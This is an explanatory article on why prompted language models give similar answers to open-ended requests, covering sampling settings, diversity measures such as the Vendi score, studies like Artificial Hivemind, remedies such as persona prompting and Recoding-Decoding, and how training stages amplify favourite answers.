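# Why prompted language models give similar answers, and whether generating ideas before applying constraints makes them more varied

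## What similar outputs are and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Many of the requests they receive, such as for a café name, a story plot or a class exercise, have no single right answer. Homogeneity is the similarity among answers to the same open-ended request, whether they come from one model or several. A related term, mode collapse, refers to a model giving mostly a few typical answers when many would be acceptable.

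In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" fifty times to each of 25 models. The 1,250 replies fell into two visible groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. The phrasing varied much more than the image. Sometimes even the phrasing is the same. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

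A person who asks once can't notice this, and the one reply may be good. The harm is to groups. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) write in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that consumers get less choice if firms that brainstorm with the same models all bet on the same few products. They also cite an analysis of 41 million research papers, which found that AI tools raised individual scientists' productivity while the range of topics across science shrank. Teachers who generate practice exercises in bulk need the exercises to differ. Jiang and colleagues raise the more speculative worry that people who read similar text for long enough may start to think alike.

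### How a model picks its words

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, z_v, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Because the draw is random, one prompt can produce different replies, but they may still be similar. For example, if "river" has nearly all the probability after "Time is a", nearly every draw will be "river".

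Temperature, written T, changes how evenly the probability spreads:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_w / T), where the sum runs over all tokens w.

At a temperature of T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks the top one. Higher values flatten the distribution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, gives 1.0 to 1.2 as a common range for creative writing.

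By the formula, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities at temperature T is the T-th root of their ratio at temperature 1. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, a ratio of about 76 to 1. At temperature 3, the probabilities are 34.4% and 8.1%, and the ratio is the cube root of the earlier one, a little over 4 to 1. The six tokens in the paper's list together drop from almost 100% to 54%. High temperature ruins text because the other 46% goes to the rest of the vocabulary, most of which makes no sense at that point. Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 17.5% of a set of school arithmetic problems at temperature 1 and none at 1.5.

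Top-p and min-p cut off that long tail of unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales what remains. In the flattened rainbow sentence, a top-p of 0.9 still keeps many tokens, so "light" rises only to 38.2%. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed, keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With min-p at 0.1 and "light" at 34.4%, a token needs at least 3.44%. Only "light" and "sunlight" qualify, and after rescaling they have 80.9% and 19.1%. The threshold is lower when the model is less certain. In a fight scene that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", the top token at temperature 3 has 11.9%, so min-p keeps any token above about 1.2%.

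Both settings only remove tokens, so by themselves they make output less varied. They are useful because they let someone raise the temperature without getting nonsense, and min-p seems to do this better than top-p. On the same arithmetic problems at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. The wider claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity is disputed. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the original evidence and found no advantage on the benchmarks once the comparison accounted for how many settings were tuned for each method. It also found that, where two scores from an AI judge were available, the original paper had reported the higher one for min-p and the lower one for top-p.

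Users cannot change temperature or top-p on several recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any non-default value for either setting, and Anthropic recommends prompting instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always does. The same page warns that Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". The prompt is therefore the main thing users can still change to get more varied answers from these models.

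### From base model to assistant

Sampling settings act on probabilities that training has already fixed. The first stage of training produces a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort. To get answers, researchers therefore put examples before the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used three sample questions with answers before each real question. Because base models also copy formatting from the samples, such as bulleted lists, the study included a second version with the formatting marks removed.

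Developers next train the base model on example instructions and suitable answers, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

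*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the amounts of training data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Its base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Instruction tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples, DPO about 200,000 pairs, and the last stage about 105,000 prompts. The worked examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training on text written by other models could make models from different makers more alike, and Jiang and colleagues list it among the possible causes of the similarity they found.

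Training may narrow a model's outputs at more than one stage. Deng and colleagues argue that the base model already blends the writing of millions of people into one distribution, whereas each human author draws on a small stock of knowledge particular to them. Preference training then pools the judgments of many annotators into one signal, which favours whatever most of them like. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how much each stage contributes. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examines this by comparing versions of two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, saved after successive stages of training.

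### Within a session, across sessions and between models

Within-session diversity is the variety among ideas in one conversation, and across-session diversity is the variety among independent conversations. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot for three metaphors about time, and both receive a river, a thief and a weaver. Within-session diversity is high because each list contains three different ideas, but across-session diversity is zero because the lists are the same. If one person instead received three river metaphors and the other received three thief metaphors, within-session diversity would be low and across-session diversity would be high.

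These patterns have different causes. Within a conversation, everything the model has already written affects its next prediction. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a smart device with progress tracking appears early in a list of fitness products and steers later ideas towards more sensors and analytics. Psychologists call this effect "fixation" when it happens in people. Separate conversations share no text, but they produce similar answers because the model draws on the same probabilities each time. Different models have different probabilities, so similarity between them must come from something their training had in common.

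A remedy for one kind of similarity may therefore do nothing for the others. An instruction to make ten ideas differ applies within a single conversation, so a thousand people who use it may still get much the same ten ideas. Giving each conversation its own invented persona can make conversations differ more from one another, but the persona stays in the prompt throughout and, as Deng and colleagues found, can make the ideas within each conversation more alike. Sending a request to several models helps only as far as the models differ. A claim that a prompt "increases diversity" is hard to interpret without knowing which ideas the researchers compared with each other.

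### Turning similarity into a number

Most experiments begin with an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a set of replies, researchers compute the cosine for every pair (1,225 pairs for fifty replies) and take the average.

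The resulting mean pairwise cosine similarity is hard to interpret without a reference point. Jiang and colleagues paired replies at random from their whole pool, so the two texts in a pair usually answered different questions, and got similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. They note that this only gives a sense of the scale. Two sensible answers to the same question, such as two metaphors about time, will score higher than answers to unrelated questions because they share a subject, however original they are.

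An average also hides the structure of a set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that estimates how many effectively distinct items a set contains. Take n texts and write the similarity of every pair into a square table K, with 1s on the diagonal because each text is identical to itself. Divide every entry by n and compute the eigenvalues λ of the result, which are numbers that summarise how the table breaks up into independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so one can read them as shares of a whole. The Vendi score is

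exp(−Σ λ log λ),

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is largest when they are equal. Ecologists use the same formula to count species: a population divided evenly among n species gets a score of n, and one in which a single species dominates gets a score closer to 1.

Four texts are enough to see it work. Let texts 1 and 2 be identical, let texts 3 and 4 be identical, and let the two pairs have nothing in common. The table K has these rows:

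| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Text 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the matrix by 4 gives two separate blocks in which every entry is 1/4. Each block has the eigenvalues 1/2 and 0. The entropy is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, and its exponential is 2, so the four texts count as two distinct ideas. If three of the texts were identical and the fourth was different, the nonzero eigenvalues would be 3/4 and 1/4, and the score would fall to about 1.75 because one idea dominates. With real embeddings, the similarities and scores lie between those for identical and completely distinct texts. Fifty texts with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score about 3.5.

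Friedman and Dieng mainly object that average similarity becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large set split evenly among unrelated ideas, going from 2 ideas to 4 lowers the average from about 0.5 to about 0.25, while going from 20 to 40 lowers it only from 0.05 to 0.025. The Vendi score doubles in both cases. However, it cannot exceed the number of texts, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

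In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures. They built series of datasets in which one property increased in known steps, for instance from 10 topics to 50, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance, which falls as mean similarity rises, did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score, and they advise against using it. Its ranking also changed with the embedding model. The test used sets of 10,000 single sentences from Wikipedia, which are very different from fifty full replies to one prompt, so the exact ranking of measures may not carry over. The effect of the embedding model is harder to dismiss, because every score of this kind depends on one.

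### When wording passes for meaning

Deng and colleagues show that embeddings can give a misleading measure of how similar two ideas are. In their study, one person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit daily, such as apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. These ideas are nearly the same, but the cosine similarity of the two texts was 0.37. Two ideas from a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71. The scores are misleading because people word the same idea differently, while a model uses similar sentences to describe different products.

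The Vendi score has the same problem because it is calculated from the same similarities. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues it uses are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The fruit pair would count as about 1.9 distinct ideas and the exercise equipment pair as about 1.5, but most readers would rank them the other way around.

In the second example, the kettlebell and the jump rope both come with sensors, tracking and a companion app, so someone could fairly call them one idea applied to two objects, and part of the 0.71 would then reflect meaning. The general point still holds, because Deng and colleagues also compared people and models using product categories instead of embeddings. The conditions ranked in the same order under both measures, but the gap between people and an unaided model was two to three times as large with embeddings. Embeddings are safer for comparing two prompts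 on the same model, where the writing style is roughly constant, than for comparing models with people. Even on the same model, a prompt that changes the style can change the score without changing the ideas.

### Counting only usable answers

None of these measures accounts for the quality of an answer. Fifty strings of random words would score as highly diverse, and Friedman and Dieng say that their score needs a measure of quality beside it. This matters in practice because raising the temperature far enough produces such strings.

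Research on human creativity distinguishes divergent thinking, which is producing many different ideas without judging them, from convergent thinking, which is choosing one idea and refining it to meet the requirements. A method that encourages only divergent thinking can raise a diversity score with answers that nobody could use.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, deal with this by removing unusable answers before measuring variety. They generate programming exercises, each of which must pass three checks. A second language model writes a solution, which must pass the exercise's own tests. The same model then judges whether the exercise fits the requested theme and programming concept, and whether it gives a student enough information to solve it. They call the Vendi score of the exercises that pass all three checks "effective diversity".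 For their most varied method, a set of fifty exercises contained about 13 distinct ones before filtering and about 12 after, so very little of the variety came from broken exercises. The filter can also make mistakes. If the judge mistook unusual exercises for irrelevant ones, it would remove the most exercises from the method that produced the most unusual ones.

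## One hundred open questions put to 25 models

### Collecting the questions

Jiang and colleagues wanted real user requests, so they began with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They kept English, non-toxic messages of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models, which left 37,426. GPT-4o then judged whether each message had one right answer or several, and reworded the unclear ones. This gave 26,070 open-ended queries, which they named Infinity-Chat, and 8,817 closed ones. Of the open-ended queries, 58% ask for creative writing and 15% ask for ideas.

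The main experiments used 100 queries, chosen as a representative sample. To check how open-ended these were, 86 people rated them, with three people per query. For 89 of the 100, most of the query's raters called it open-ended. But they disagreed about how open-ended the queries were. In 35% of judgments the number of reasonable answers was put above 20, and in 19% it was put below three.

Some of the hundred questions leave little room for different answers. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026), which reuses the set, labels "Create a short summary about the Nissan R390" as low in openness, and any two accurate summaries of one car will be similar. Jiang and colleagues checked how much this matters by separating out the queries for which at least one rater saw more than 20 possible answers. Across 42 models, replies to those queries had an average similarity of 0.800, against 0.837 for the rest.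 Narrow queries therefore raise the overall figure a little, but most of the similarity remains without them.

### Fifty answers from each model

Each of the 25 models answered each query 50 times, independently, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, for a total of 125,000 replies. For every combination of model and query, Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of replies. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations.

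The 25 models were the largest or strongest of their families. Over the full list of more than 70 models, the share above 0.8 drops to 70%, mostly because small models' answers vary more. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share was 24% for the model with half a billion parameters, 66% for the one with 7 billion and 74% for the one with 72 billion. Stronger models may assign more probability to the typical answer, or weak models may give more off-task answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it did not measure quality.

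Rewording a query made the replies only slightly less similar. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 queries, and 42 models answered all the versions. The average similarity was 0.821 between replies to the same wording and 0.781 between replies to different wordings of the same query.

### Agreement between models

Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. One version of GPT-4o scored 0.88 against itself, 0.81 against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So a user who switches models gets some extra variety, but the amount depends on which two models they use.

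Some of the overlap is word for word. When asked for a short description of a slim iPhone case with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". This match is more surprising than the identical mottos from two versions of Qwen, because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are made by different companies.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 replies to each query and picked the 50 that were most alike. If every model had a distinct way of answering, those 50 would all come from one model. On average, they came from about eight. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that if the models were impossible to tell apart, 50 replies drawn at random would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap but remain partly distinct.

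### One river and a few weavers

The replies about time are the paper's best-known example. An earlier version said that they "form just two primary clusters", one around the metaphor of time as a river and the other around time as a weaver. The current caption refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which is more careful because a 2D projection discards most of the information in an embedding. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained replies from 43 of the original models and found that the two axes of such a projection captured only 18–19% of the variation.

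They then had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each of the 2,150 replies and record what the reply compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, so one idea dominates and the second cluster is a small minority. The other comparisons were each rare, but the labels covered 78 different things even without one model that answered with long lists. The models can evidently produce other metaphors, though they seldom do.

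### How similar would different ideas be?

Jiang and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that randomly paired replies, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, are not a matched baseline for the 0.8 figure. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from the original models' replies by pairing answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when the researchers sorted the ideas by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 when they had Claude Fable 5 read the text.

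A score of 0.8 is therefore only about 0.1 above what different ideas get, and between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded it. This especially weakens the evidence of agreement between models, because the range of scores between models starts at 0.71, which is no higher than the score for different ideas. But it does not explain all of the similarity, because even in the min-p test, which was meant to increase variety, the original replies passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. The stricter baseline may also be too high, since it comes from models that could share habits of style.

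The main study's biggest gap is the lack of human answers to the same queries. People asked for a metaphor about time might also choose the river very often, since it is an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes a human comparison. Replies from one model had a mean similarity of 0.857, replies from different models had 0.750, and answers that people gave to the same prompts had 0.657. The fair comparison is between the last two, which differ by about 0.09, because fifty answers from one person would probably be alike too. Models were more alike than people in every language tested, so the problem is not limited to English, the only language in the original queries. Part of the 0.09 gap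 may still come from wording.

### Why raising the temperature does so little

Suppose that, when choosing the word that determines its metaphor, a model gives "river" a probability of 0.99 and "thief" 0.01. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the ratio between them, so 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1, and the probabilities become 0.91 and 0.09. Four or five of fifty replies would then use "thief", when most likely none would have before. If replies with the same idea have a similarity of 0.9 and replies with different ideas 0.7, the average similarity falls only from 0.90 to 0.87.

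The higher temperature also applies to every other word in the reply. Suppose that at some point in a sentence one token is right, with a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, and a thousand unsuitable tokens share the other 0.01. At temperature 2 the combined probability of the unsuitable tokens is 0.76, so the sentence will probably go wrong.

Min-p is meant to prevent this. Jiang and colleagues tried it with a temperature of 2.0 and a min-p of 0.1, and found fewer similarities above 0.9. Still, 81% of response pairs exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. (The earlier 79% was a share of averages rather than of pairs, so the drop from 79 to 61 is only a rough guide.)

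The gain may have been limited because min-p removes unusual ideas along with nonsense. If the software applies the temperature first, a min-p of 0.1 at temperature 2 removes every token that was originally less than a hundredth as likely as the top one. In the example, "thief" only just survives, and the filter removes any rarer metaphor. It uses only probabilities, so it can't distinguish an unusual idea from a mistake.

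In the earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concluded from this result that the remedy had to come from training. In the current version, they count sampling methods as part of the solution but prefer not to leave users to configure them. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about others, and that Jiang and colleagues did not show that any change in training would work better. Two methods from 2026 test the earlier, stronger claim.

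### Filtering before heating

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Hivemind*, first filter tokens with top-p at temperature 1, while the model's probabilities still separate sensible tokens from nonsense. They then raise the temperature to 4 or more among the remaining tokens, so the nonsense they filtered out can't return at any temperature. If two tokens survive with original probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10, rescaling gives 0.89 and 0.11. At temperature 4 these become 0.63 and 0.37, and at 32, which they also tried, 0.52 and 0.48.

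This has no effect where one token is almost certain, because a token with a probability of 0.99 fills a top-p of 0.9 by itself, leaving no other token to sample. The other half of the method gets around this by changing the probabilities. The model picks a persona at random, describes it, and then answers as that persona. Different personas, such as a retired sailor and a bored child, make different next words likely.

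Fu and colleagues tested five open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on the Infinity-Chat queries. Combining the persona with the filtered temperature reduced average similarity within a model from about 0.85 to about 0.65, while neither method alone brought it below 0.7. Similarity between models fell from above 0.7 to below 0.6, although the models could easily have all invented the same personas. Most of the gain occurred by temperature 4. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies at that temperature for coherence, grammar and relevance to the prompt, giving them an average of more than 7.5 out of 10, compared with about 7 at the highest temperature.

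The method roughly doubles the wait before the answer begins, because the model writes the persona first. The filter requires control over the sampling software, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude. Fu and colleagues did not count distinct ideas, so the fall of 0.20 could be partly a change of voice, since a sailor and a child can both say that time is a river.

### Forcing a random start

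Luo, King and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, take a different approach called Recoding-Decoding, which gets its randomness from word lists outside the model. Before each sentence, the software draws one of 2,000 common English nouns and puts a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" in front of the prompt. It also draws the first three letters of a common word and places them at the start of the new sentence. The model then completes the sentence with its ordinary settings. At the end, a language model corrects the grammar.

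In an example from Luo and colleagues, the prompt asks for a world history book topic. The model may write "Pasta and the silk road" when given FOOD and the letters "Pas", or "Tibetan sky burials" when given SKY and "Tib". These cues disturb the output once per sentence, and the model can build something sensible around them, whereas high temperature disturbs every word.

The largest effect came from asking GPT-5.1 a thousand times for five interesting battlefields in world history. Ordinary sampling produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, while Recoding-Decoding produced 1,307 across most of the world. A fact-check with another model found that 113 of the 5,000 answers from Recoding-Decoding were irrelevant, compared with none from ordinary sampling.

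Luo and colleagues compared Recoding-Decoding with raising the temperature on GPT-3.5. They collected ideas on 50 topics, grouped similar ones and counted the groups. Raising the temperature from 1.4 to 1.6 increased the average number of groups from 201 to 236, but the share of relevant answers fell from 99.2% to 92.0%. At 1.7 the number of groups began to fall, and at 1.8 the model often produced garbled text that grammar correction could not repair. Recoding-Decoding produced 333 groups, and 98.7% of its answers were relevant. The high-temperature text went through the same grammar correction, so that step alone does not explain the difference.

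The method also did well on short runs. Luo and colleagues took 100 prompts for which human answers already existed and collected five answers to each. All five were distinct for 95% of prompts with Recoding-Decoding, 85% with verbalized sampling (which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities), 82% with people and 15% with ordinary sampling. Someone looking for an overlooked research topic may want more variety than people produce, but someone naming a café probably doesn't.

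The grammar step doubles the number of tokens. It also lowers relevance on some material, such as questions from a history forum, where GPT-5.1's relevance fell from 99.9% to 94.8% even though partly relevant answers received full credit. The grammar prompt also includes an instruction to correct nonsensical content, so some of the sense in the final text may come from that correction.

The bigger gap is that Luo and colleagues chose not to measure the quality of the ideas, because automatic scorers give higher scores to conventional answers. One scorer gave "The Enlightenment in Europe" 10 out of 10 as a book topic and Tibetan sky burial 2. That is a fair objection to the scorer, but we still don't know how many of the extra ideas anyone would use. The suggestions for a parade float, for example, included a striking upside-down golf course but also a less striking "quirky job fair".

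*Gacha Decoding* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on token randomness for variety. It treats variety as a matter of following instructions, and reports up to 2.4 times the Vendi score of earlier methods at similar or higher quality. The gains persist with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token and sampling adds no randomness.

These results support a narrow version of the claim that sampling cannot fix the problem. Filtered temperature alone left similarity above 0.7, and the larger improvements came from changing the text the model continues, with a persona or a few random letters. The results contradict the broader claim that only new training will help, because these improvements required no retraining.

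### Newer models

The 25 models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 15 models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked for metaphors on twelve subjects, using the original sampling settings where the provider allowed it. The average similarity between replies from the same model was 0.805. The river appeared in 80.5% of the replies about time, but time was one of the least varied subjects, so this famous example makes the problem look somewhat worse than it usually is. The prompts differ from the original hundred, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but there is no sign that newer models have become more varied.

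Luo and colleagues found signs of the opposite. Across their 50 topics, an AI judge scored the variety of ordinary output at 0.64 for GPT-3.5, 0.59 for GPT-5.1 and 0.47 for Gemini 3. They attribute the decline to training that rewards correct answers, which concentrates probability on the most likely ones. Three models from two companies are thin evidence for a trend, and neither study covers GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Opus models that reject changes to temperature. Fu and colleagues' filter cannot run on those models. Recoding-Decoding can be tried on them, because Luo and colleagues also made it work through an ordinary chat interface by asking the model to complete a sentence given its first three letters.

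## Metaphors traced back through training

For several years, the usual explanation for this similarity was the training that turns a base model into an assistant, mainly preference training. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), an influential early account, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which was trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same words each time that there was no one answer, and many of its tokens had probabilities above 99%. When Janus changed words in the middle of a reply, the text usually still ended with the same sentence. For a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The two models' rankings of the numbers looked mostly unrelated, which suggested that training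 had created new preferences.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and added a correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in this model than in models trained with RLHF. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly if models trained with it wrote some of the samples, because fine-tuning could have taught text-davinci-002 to reproduce their patterns.

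More controlled comparisons followed. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise text and found that reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied than instruction tuning did, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. The tuned models did worse at tasks that reward unpredictability, such as rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities. In a small poetry contest, human judges ranked a base model's poem most original on all four topics, but never most pleasant.

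Training may instead have enlarged a preference the base model already had. When West and Potts asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 far too often, but 7 was also the base model's most common answer, by a much smaller margin. West returned to this possibility with Alexandrine Fortier and Hazel Chen in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*

### Similar answers after the first stage

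Fortier and colleagues tested two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after every stage of training. Each version answered each of the 100 Infinity-Chat queries fifty times, using the original study's sampling settings. The table gives the average cosine similarity between replies to the same query. The final models had also gone through reinforcement learning.

| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final model |
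|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Answers are already highly similar before any preference training. The queries that drew the most uniform answers after instruction tuning largely did so at later stages too, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. The paper prints one reply from each model at each stage to a request for a metaphor about time, and all twelve compare time to a river.

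Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest, which is fair for Olmo 3 but less so for Tülu 3, where DPO added almost 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies expressing different ideas typically score about 0.7, and the smaller Tülu model is at that level after instruction tuning. If this baseline applies to these models, much of the detectable similarity in Tülu 3 came from DPO.

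The comparison also leaves out the base models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning caused the high similarity or the base models' answers were already that similar.

### Revealed, amplified or introduced

Suppose a tuned model nearly always compares time to a river. Training could have brought this about in three ways:

- **Revealed:** the river was already the base model's favourite for this kind of text, and training only made the model produce this kind of text more often.
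- **Amplified:** the river already had a noticeable share of the probability, and training increased it.
- **Introduced:** the river had almost no probability, and training made it a favourite.

The difference between the first two is easier to see in numbers. A base model that receives a request for a metaphor may continue it as a one-line metaphor, a school worksheet, a forum argument or something else. The overall probability of a river is

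P(river) = Σ P(k) × P(river | k),

where k runs over the kinds of text that could follow. Suppose one-line metaphors have a probability of 20% and mention a river 80% of the time, while everything else mentions one 5% of the time. The total is 0.16 + 0.04, or 20%. If training raises the probability of a one-line metaphor to 95% and changes nothing else, the total becomes 76%. The model now looks collapsed although its preference among metaphors is the same as before. Amplification would instead raise the 80% itself.

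If training reveals a favourite answer the model already had, that answer should appear even if the training data never mention it, and the right prompt should bring it out of the model before that training. If training mainly amplifies favourites, an added example should have more effect when its idea is already common. If training introduces a favourite, it should appear only if the data contain it. Amplifying and introducing differ only in degree, because a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

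### Teaching only the form

To test the first prediction, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction set that contains no requests for metaphors. They added thirty such requests, with replies of the form "[topic] is a [image]". In these, they left out the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the images that might have influenced the answers. They then collected 100 metaphors on each topic.

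The model still repeated certain images. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. The metaphors for hope were more varied, with a compass slightly more common than the rest. On average across the five topics, the most common image appeared in 39% of the answers. A different sentence pattern, "Like [image], [topic] is", produced similar images, but the answers were less concentrated on the most common ones. Since the added examples did not contain these favourites, the model must have learned them in its earlier training.

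The next experiment added one metaphor per topic to the training data, with an instruction worded exactly like the test prompt. When the added metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. A third version used foods, including "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". None of the foods became common in the answers, and 48% of the metaphors for time still described it as a river. Although each added metaphor appeared only once in the training data, the model had trained on it about fourteen times by then.

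This fits amplification well, but the paper's conclusion that tuning can amplify favourites but not introduce them is too strong. When Fortier and colleagues added copies of the sandwich metaphor to a small training set, five to seven copies, less than 1% of the set, were enough for the model to learn it. Olmo 3's reasoning version learned from millions of examples written by just two other models. If those models repeat a favourite image, the set could easily contain it many times. Fortier and colleagues did not test whether real training sets contain such repetition.

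The failed food metaphors still made the model's most common image less frequent on all five topics in a repeat of the experiment that updated all of its weights. The paper gives this effect little attention. Photographs, for example, fell from 79% of nostalgia metaphors to 32% after the researchers added one about a cupcake, although no answer mentioned a cupcake. Unusual examples may therefore reduce a model's reliance on a favourite image even when it doesn't copy them. Fortier and colleagues infer that more varied tuning data might not be a direct solution to homogeneity, but this result suggests it could still help.

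Sustained training can go further and reverse a preference. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They trained separate copies of three models towards each side of six such value differences. The trained side became the default every time, even where the original model had leaned the other way, and the preference carried over to new topics and to answers in the model's own words. Both answers were already plausible, so the training changed which one the models favoured rather than teaching them a new idea. With enough training, the models also got worse at arguing the other side when told to, so a prompt may not always recover answers that training has made less likely.

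### A base model that starts like an assistant

The remaining prediction was that a prompt alone would bring out the favourite metaphors. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete the line "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, comparing time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same line, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

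Time was again the extreme case. On the other four topics, the most common image accounted for between 16% and 56% of the answers. Prompting and training also produced different common images. With the assistant-like opening, the Llama base model most often called nostalgia a time machine and language a bridge, whereas the fine-tuned version most often called them a photograph and a map. So the base model seems to have several likely images for a topic, and the surrounding text affects which one it produces.

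A test with example metaphors supports this. Fortier and colleagues placed three metaphors about other subjects before the unfinished line about time. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of the completions used a river and 17% a thief. After three less common ones, which involved a library, a garden and a kettle, rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, and the rest used 26 other images. None of the images in the examples became a common choice. The model seems to have responded to how conventional the examples were, which is an encouraging sign that prompts can increase variety.

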